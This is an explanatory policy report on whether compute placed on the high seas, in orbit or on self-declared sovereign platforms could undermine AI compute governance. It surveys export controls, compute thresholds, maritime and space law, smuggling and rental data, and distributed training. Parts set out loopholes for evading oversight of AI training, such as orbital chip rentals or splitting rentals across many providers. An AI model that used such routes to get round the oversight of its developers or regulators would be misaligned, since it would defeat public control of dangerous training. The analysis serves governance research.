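# Could compute beyond national jurisdiction undermine AI compute governance?

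## What compute governance controls, and which places lie outside national territory

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, counting or monitoring the chips and data centers it runs on. States also govern AI through rules on data, products and companies, but compute governance depends more on physical location. A data center sits in some country and draws on its power grid, and the operator cannot easily keep that country's inspectors out. Some people hope, and others fear, that a developer could avoid this oversight by putting its hardware outside every state's territory, whether on the high seas, in orbit or on a platform whose owners declare it a country.

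### Why chips give governments a hold

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy across a border undetected, but computing power comes from machines. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of where the world's AI chips are located, takes up an argument by Girish Sastry and colleagues that compute is observable and measurable, and that governments can restrict it because it is physical. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, most often Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), linked in a cluster so that they can work on one job. The building that houses them draws megawatts of power. Officials can count the chips, measure the power use and ask the operator who is training what.

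Few firms make such chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads in design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Each of these firms sits at a chokepoint, a step that an operator cannot avoid and that few suppliers or states control.

The finished chips are concentrated too. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the "regions" (groups of data centers) of the six largest public cloud companies. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of the 101 regions that offered GPUs, 49 were in China or the United States. Only nine offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The count is three years old and leaves out private clusters and the number of chips in each region. It still shows that most countries host no such hardware, so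 most governments have none to regulate.

The study also names two kinds of power that do not depend on hosting hardware. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading developers, and the European Union has jurisdiction over a market that developers want to sell in. A company that moves its chips out to sea takes them away from the government that hosted them, but it still has a home state, staff and customers. Anyone who claims that the company has escaped regulation has to account for those as well.

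### Export controls, reporting duties and treaty limits

The United States has restricted exports of advanced GPUs to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with two modified models, the A800 and H800, and the government soon restricted those too. Export controls apply before a chip reaches its destination, so a buyer who plans to install chips on a ship faces the same controls as any other buyer.

Reporting duties instead depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation set by a legislature. Developers that exceed it must give the authorities information. Training computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

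The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main current laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version current at July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change the figure as chips and algorithms improve, and it can also designate individual models on other grounds. Under Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its powers over these models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

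The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text. It therefore applies to a model trained on a barge and sold in Paris. However, the act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that trained a model outside the EU, whether at sea or in Texas, and used it only there for its own purposes would probably have no obligations under the act.

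California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, uses a threshold ten times higher. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, and must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenues above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act defines a developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, without mentioning location, so a company that moved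 its computers elsewhere would still meet the definition. California would still need some connection with the company to enforce the act.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 threshold, but its duties apply only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company that trained a model in orbit could still fall under the act by offering the model to New Yorkers, or perhaps by having engineers in Manhattan run the training. It would then have 72 hours to report an incident.

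California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As of early December 2026, the federal government has tried for a year to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up much of the California and New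 York laws. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants a version that leaves stricter state laws in place.

Treaty limits on training exist only as proposals. In the usual design, states would agree on a ceiling for the computation used in any one training run, declare their large clusters and let inspectors check the declarations. The main worry would then be undeclared clusters, which their operators hide from the authority that should know about them. Whether the treaty covered hardware outside national territory would depend largely on its wording. A treaty that required each party to stop training above the ceiling on its territory would not cover ships and satellites, but one that applied to every place under a party's "jurisdiction or control", the wording used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would cover both.

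### The claim that hardware can escape

Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that states would struggle to govern AI computing in orbit. The article responds to SpaceX's filing with the US communications regulator for a network of one million solar-powered computing satellites. An orbital data center here means one or more satellites that carry AI chips and sell or use their computing. Sharma grants that the United States keeps jurisdiction over such hardware, but the user's home country has no means of applying its own data law there. A court on Earth cannot seize a server 500 kilometers overhead, an inspector cannot board it, and no treaty obliges the United States to enforce another country's privacy law. Sharma concludes that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned,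 or inspected", and that companies which put their most powerful models there would be immune to states' "kill-switches".

The best-known proposal for the sea is a stranger one, the "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster". It would be a barge moored in international waters, with 10,000 H100 chips, its own security force and the status of a "sovereign nation state". An outfit named Del Complex announced it the same week that President Biden signed an executive order, at the end of October 2023, requiring companies to tell the government when they were training a powerful model. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Del Complex's post drew more than two million views, and the programmer John Carmack asked technical questions about the barge's power supply. *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean*, in Tom's Hardware, treated the idea half seriously and repeated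 Del Complex's argument for statehood: the barge would have a permanent population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states.

Del Complex's AI barge did not exist. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* reported that Del Complex was not a real AI company and traced it to Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer. Its website had AI-generated pictures with garbled text, and it sold clothing and NFTs (digital collectibles). Crispin agreed to answer questions only in character, as a Del Complex researcher. Crispin told Data Center Dynamics, for *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*, that Del Complex was an "alternate reality corporation" with "feet in both worlds", and later insisted in public that it was a legally recognized corporation and that "I don't deal in satire". Crispin did not call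 it an art project in either exchange, but that is the fairest description, because an artist made it, it stayed in character throughout, and nobody has produced evidence of a vessel or chips.

The published figures for BlueSea were also inconsistent. Data Center Dynamics put the cost of the chips at about $300 million, which fits 10,000 single chips, and the power at about 100 megawatts, which fits 10,000 servers with eight chips each. BlueSea is useful mainly because it is a complete example of the wish to place compute beyond national jurisdiction, and because many readers found it plausible.

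### What the law is at sea and in orbit

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state sovereignty over the water out to 12 nautical miles. The exclusive economic zone extends from there to 200 nautical miles. Foreign ships may sail through it freely, but Article 60 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorize and regulate artificial islands there and any installations that serve an economic purpose. A data center on fixed legs 100 miles off Portugal would need Portugal's permission.

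Beyond that zone are the high seas, over which no state may claim sovereignty. A ship there is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the state where its owner has registered it, apart from a few exceptions such as piracy. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise this jurisdiction effectively. A BlueSea barge registered in Panama would be subject to Panamanian law wherever it went. Declaring the barge a country would not help its owner much, since the convention does not give artificial islands the status of islands or a territorial sea.

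The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 takes a similar approach. Article II bars any state from claiming sovereignty over space. Article VI makes states responsible for their nationals' activities there, including those of private companies, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorize and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. An American company's satellite registered in the United States therefore has two legal ties to the country, through its owner and through its registration.

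Sharma's commentary slightly misreads Article VI by assigning the duty of supervision to the satellite's "Launching State". The duty is broader than this reading suggests, because it covers the company's activity for as long as that activity continues. To halt a training run on a satellite, the United States can order the company's staff on the ground to stop it. In proposing that international law require monitoring software in the hardware of orbital servers, Sharma also assumes that states can dictate terms before launch.

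A narrower version of the argument still matters. India or France has no such hold over an American satellite and would have to rely on its power over the company's local business. Supervision may also be thin in practice. US space licensing, for instance, focuses on launch safety, collisions and radio interference, and includes little scrutiny of what a satellite computes in orbit. Some laws do not apply in orbit, such as zoning, grid-connection rules and most environmental review, though none of these was written to govern AI.

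### Where the gaps are

A vessel with no valid registration is stateless, and no flag state's law applies aboard. Such a vessel is the closest thing to the lawless platform in the BlueSea pictures, but statelessness gives it little protection. Article 110 of the sea convention allows any state's warship to stop and board a stateless vessel, and no government has standing to protest on the vessel's behalf. States disagree about whether the boarding state may then apply its own criminal law. The United States holds that it may, and prosecutes drug smugglers on that basis. The law on fixed structures on the high seas is even less settled, because the convention allows states to build them but has no article assigning jurisdiction over them.

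Lenient registries are the more practical gap. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's shipping, mostly for owners who live elsewhere, and a flag state without an AI law has none to enforce on board. The same could happen with satellites if a government offered easy registration and light supervision to attract business.

A treaty binds only its parties, so a treaty limit on training would not bind a state that declined to sign, whether the cluster was in its capital or at sea under its flag. A state can still be bound by rules in a treaty it has not joined if those rules are also customary law. The United States, for example, has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but treats most of it as customary law.

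### Three things "escape" can mean

"Escaping regulation" can refer to any of three situations, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

- No law applies. Only a stateless vessel or an unclaimed structure on the high seas comes close, and even there the operator and crew normally have nationalities, so their home states can legislate for them.
- A lenient law applies. A company registers its ship or satellite in a state that asks nothing of AI developers. This can be perfectly legal. It frees the company from rules tied to the location of hardware, but not from rules tied to its nationality or its customers, unless it also moves its headquarters and gives up those markets.
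- A strict law applies but the state cannot enforce it, because it does not know of the training run, cannot reach the people responsible, or is unwilling to pay the price of acting. Sharma's remarks about seizure and inspection belong here, although the title of the commentary speaks of a legal vacuum.

The BlueSea announcement promised the first. A real company would more likely seek the second. A government concerned about a secret project should worry most about the third.

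Whichever is the aim, an attempt at frontier training (training a model about as capable as the best of its time) needs several things at once:

- advanced chips, in large numbers, with replacements as they fail
- electric power and a way to get rid of the heat
- a site: a ship, a platform or a group of satellites
- for orbit, a rocket and a state willing to license the launch
- communications, by cable, radio or laser, to load data, direct the work and bring out the trained model or its answers
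- money, from investors or customers who are themselves within some state's reach
- freedom from reprisal, since a government that objects can use sanctions, arrests or a navy

The operator needs all of these for as long as the work lasts, so a government may be able to stop the work by cutting off only one, provided that the operator has no substitute and the government finds out in time.

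## How much computing a frontier training run needs

The number of chips that a ship or a group of satellites would have to carry depends on how long the operator is willing to wait:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data, other chips or repairs. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 40% is a reasonable utilization for a well-run cluster. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the California and New York laws begin to apply, would take them about 29 days. With 10,000 H100s, the number on the imaginary BlueSea barge, the same run would take about 290 days.

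We can check the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, because Meta published unusually full details. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, for which the formula gives 67 days. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours, equal to 78 days on the full cluster, so utilization over the whole job was closer to 34%.

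Breakdowns account for some of the difference. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that run, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. By contrast, 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, so a developer that can train that way needs about half the time.

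### Power, and the largest clusters of 2026

The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster, including the rest of the servers and the network switches, draws about 150 megawatts, or perhaps 200 with denser hardware. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 15 megawatts but would take ten times as long to complete the same training run, so either cluster would use roughly 100 gigawatt-hours.

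In September 2024 the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100s. Sites that size are no longer unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824. Epoch AI expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time.

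Most of the chips at these sites are newer than the H100, so comparisons use the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, eleven times the record of two years earlier. If one job used the whole site at 40% utilization, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in under three days. In practice, SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor share the site. By the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's data listed more than twenty sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in the United States. China has less computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which works out to roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents.

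A hidden project on the scale of 100,000 H100s would therefore be about a tenth the size of the leading gigawatt-scale sites, but it would still be a large industrial plant.

### Why the required size keeps falling

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of the models used considerably less, and that Anthropic has argued since June for a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

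Outside estimates put some frontier training runs above 10^26 FLOP and others below it. In a comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the next one will take about 1.5 × 10^27. A run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than a year. Epoch AI's figures, as copied on the web page *Power & grid demand*, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest on the list, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6 × 10^25, about a sixth of the figure for the older GPT-4.5.

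Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast the requirement falls. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each model. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the model's training computation in FLOP, k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in computing, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since within each family Meta had used the same methods at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives about 6, which means that a given capability takes about six times less computation each year.

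A sixfold gain cuts the training time on the 10,000-chip cluster from 290 days to 48. The table shows the same calculation for larger sites, assuming 40% utilization and that the whole site is used for one run.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for the same capability after a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueSea, as announced | 10,000 | 289 | 48 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | about 78,000 | 37 | 6 |
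| The record site of September 2024 | 100,000 | 29 | 5 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The sixfold figure is rough. Depending on which Llama family supplies k, the yearly gain could be anything from none to fiftyfold, so the 48 days could be as many as 290 or as few as 6. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the newest family, which produces the highest values. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found a threefold yearly gain, at which the 10,000 chips would need 96 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts that threefold figure. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted both better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and projected that the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year.

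Even the lower estimates pose a problem for fixed compute thresholds. At sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about fifteen months, and a law or treaty with a fixed threshold will stop covering it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more computing over time or monitor a broad range of it from the start. An operator at sea may gain more by waiting a year than by adding a shipload of chips.

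### Matching an old model is easier than leading

An operator who waits for better algorithms can match last year's capability, but by then the leading companies will have advanced further. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. A leading company benefits from both better algorithms and more chips, while a cluster stuck at 10,000 chips benefits only from the algorithms its operator knows about. Companies keep many of their methods secret. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year.

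How much this should reassure a government depends on what it fears. A small offshore cluster looks too weak for a rival to overtake the leaders, but if the fear is one particular capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, being behind only delays the danger. backslashN has this second fear in mind when calling Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. If they first appear in models larger than Fable, a small cluster may still be years from reaching them, but nobody can yet say how large those models would have to be.

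A developer also needs computing for more than the final training run. Researchers must test ideas before committing months of computing to them, and many of the ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labor raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experimental computing raised to the power 0.45. In this model, a team with the same researchers as its rival but a hundredth of the computing would progress at about an eighth of the speed. The exponents are rough, but the model explains why a leading lab wants far more chips than the AI systems it releases seem to require. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how a lab might report its chip use, with 64% of the total going to research on new capabilities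 and 19% to serving customers.

Small experiments can also understate the value of a new method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs and help much only in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design saves 10% of the computing at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. This is mainly a problem for an operator that has to discover such methods itself, because the tests that would reveal them need a lot of computing. An operator that copied a published method and used it in a 290-day run of 10^26 FLOP would get the full benefit.

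Reinforcement learning also uses computing. In this stage, which follows the initial training on text, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software adjusts it toward the attempts that succeed. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's post, reports that the initial training of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly identical results by the usual measure, yet the models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains without a larger initial run. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP includes the computing used for reinforcement learning, though it presumably leaves out failed experiments.

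An operator that copies published methods can skip much of this research, and one that only wants to use an existing model can run a copy without training anything.

### Training spread over distant sites

The calculations so far treat the chips as one tightly linked cluster. In ordinary training, groups of chips each process a different batch of text, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and average their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, each step requires sending about 200 gigabytes. The cables inside a data center can carry that quickly, but an internet link of one gigabit per second would take 27 minutes. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

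Large companies use expensive fiber to link distant data centers for training. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together over a dedicated network. An operator without such a network has to send less data between sites.

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, does this by making the exchanges rare. Each site trains its own complete copy of the model for, say, 500 steps. The sites then average the changes made to their copies, use the result to update the shared model, and train again from there. In the example above, the sites would compute for 83 minutes and then exchange data for 27, leaving the chips idle about a quarter of the time. If they also round each number to four bits before sending it, the exchange takes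 under seven minutes and the idle time falls to about 7%. Later versions reduce idle time further by sending the data in pieces while training continues.

The startup Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. The training run used up to 112 H100s at a time, on three continents. The sites exchanged data every 100 steps in 8-bit form, which cut the traffic about 400-fold. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the sites spanned continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

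The largest training run over ordinary internet connections by spring 2026 probably produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that a loose group of participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant contributed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and the developers reported that the chips spent about 94% of the time computing. The run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, roughly 1/200 of 10^26.

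Besides causing idle time, slow links let the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model learns somewhat less from the same text. This shortfall tends to grow with the number of sites. It is modest in runs with a few sites, but that may not hold for a run two hundred times larger than Covenant-72B. Reinforcement learning suits slow links better, because distant machines can attempt problems independently and only need to send back their attempts and collect an updated model from time to time.

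Training over slow links therefore reduces the need for a single large site, but not the number of chips. In principle, an operator could divide 100,000 H100s among ten ships of 15 megawatts each, as long as every ship could hold a full copy of the model and the ships could exchange hundreds of gigabytes every hour or two. The operator would still have to buy all 100,000 chips, and some more to make up for the lost efficiency. Dispersal would mainly make the project harder to notice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts distributed training among the main threats to compute governance, and notes that software for recognizing training jobs becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work over several cloud providers. Inspectors who looked only for sites above a certain size would miss all ten ships, but they could still find the buyer if they also tracked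 chip purchases by owner.

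## Chip supply and the ways around chip controls

Governments have the most control over chips at the point of sale and less afterwards, when a buyer can resell them to smugglers or rent them to customers in other countries.

### From lithography machine to server

ASML sells TSMC machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC uses them to make processors designed by Nvidia and others, then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Server makers add power supplies, cooling and network connections, and sell the finished servers to cloud companies or resellers.

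| Step | Main companies in 2026 | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, almost alone | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging of processor and memory | mainly TSMC | Taiwan |
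| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and many others | Taiwan, United States, countries with assembly plants |

A buyer whom Nvidia refuses cannot simply order equivalent chips from TSMC. Servers are easier to get, because many firms assemble and resell them.

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that 2026 production of American-designed AI chips will equal 6.89 million Nvidia B300s. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. A B300 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the total is roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. Google's chips account for a growing share. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100s.

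At that rate, the industry produces the equivalent of 100,000 H100s about every two days. A regulator that knew only the yearly total would not notice if a cluster of that size were missing.

### How US rules stay attached to a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as of August 17, 2026, items of American origin remain subject to the regulations "wherever located". For chips made in Taiwan, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends the regulations to a foreign-made item if the item itself, or the major equipment of the plant it comes from, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to "any location worldwide".

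Whether a chip subject to the regulations needs a license depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. Moving a chip from one foreign country to another counts as a "reexport", and a change of user or use within a foreign country counts as a "transfer", so a second or third owner can need a license too. The requirement can also depend on nationality. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license wherever they are.

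eCFR's *§ 744.7 Restrictions on certain exports* allows a shipment to a foreign ship in port only if the regulations permit the shipment to the country where the ship is, its country of registry and the country that controls or charters it. A shipment to a "launch platform or facility in international waters" counts as an export to the country that owns, controls or operates the platform or facility. BIS specifies in section 734.18 that launching an item into space is not an export. However, transferring the registration, control or ownership of a satellite to a Chinese national does count as an export.

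A Chinese company therefore gains nothing by registering its barge in Panama. But the controls would not stop every barge, because they are meant mainly to keep chips from China and a few other states, not to stop unregulated training. A Swiss company could probably load H100s onto a Panamanian-registered barge in a Portuguese port without a license, since none of those countries is on the lists that trigger the requirement. BIS could add the company to its list of restricted buyers once it learned of the plan.

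The exemption for space covers only the launch. Sending chips to China for launch on a Chinese rocket would be an export to China, but an American company that launches its own chips from Florida is not exporting them.

### Smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026), an Epoch AI report, gives the most detailed recent estimate of chip smuggling to China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Juniewicz estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total computing capacity.

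Trade statistics provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, but those reasons can't easily explain a gap of about $3 billion.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The smugglers falsified shipping papers, and warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

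Juniewicz's median estimate is enough to fill more than six clusters of 100,000 H100s, so export controls alone cannot rule out an undeclared cluster of that size. A lone offshore operator would still find it harder to get chips than China's resellers do, because they serve many buyers in a country that does not enforce American law. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers of whole servers who reported their stock had about 1,200 GPUs on average, a figure CNAS considers unreliable. If it is roughly right, acquiring 100,000 chips would take the entire stock of more than eighty such sellers, any of whom might be under investigation.

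### Renting chips in another country

A company that cannot import chips can pay to use them elsewhere. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips. All of this was legal when Tan wrote in May, as was renting from a data center inside the United States.

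The rental market is much larger than the black market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House by May 2026, would count remote access to controlled chips as an export. BIS could then require licenses for rentals abroad and in the United States. Opponents expect Chinese retaliation, and some argue that the rules would push third countries toward Chinese chips. Tan adds that rentals may let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing.

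Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued an interim final rule that targets foreign data centers. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, while the agency was still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

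"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That limit is low, since 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells total about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s about 45 times.

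Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies. It removes a January 2025 export classification for trained models.

Nobody yet knows how well the rule will work. It adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a single system. A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from about 130 unconnected providers and coordinating the training with its own software, although the slow links would make this inefficient. Shell companies can also hide the customer's identity from the exporter, and the rule depends on what the exporter knows. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that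 China's Commerce Ministry has threatened to respond. When Washington widened its controls in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two governments then suspended the measures.

The rule may also leave a gap in orbit. It applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, and launching is none of these. On a literal reading, an American company could launch chips from Florida and rent them to Alibaba without a license under this rule, just as it could with chips in Texas. Signing the Chinese customer after the launch would not be a transfer either, since the regulations define a transfer as a change within "the same foreign country". The Remote Access Security Act would probably close this gap, because it regulates access to the chip rather than its movement.

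### Authority over the operator

The company that runs a data center knows who its customers are and how many chips each one rents, and it can cut them off. Its home government can use that knowledge and control even when the data center is abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much computing governments could reach this way. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality.

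American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of them by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. Using investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and another group's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate the share that the US government could reach:

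54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

This figure is rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are probably underrepresented, and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. Legal authority also does not guarantee control. If the US government ordered an American company to stop serving a customer in Malaysia and the Malaysian government ordered it to continue, the outcome would depend on diplomacy and on which government the company had more reason to fear.

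The same authority would cover an American cloud company's barge or satellite, but not a cluster that a foreign developer owns and runs itself. For such a cluster, the US government would have to rely on export controls, which still reach widely, since every AI project in the study that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is a way to find out whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

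maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

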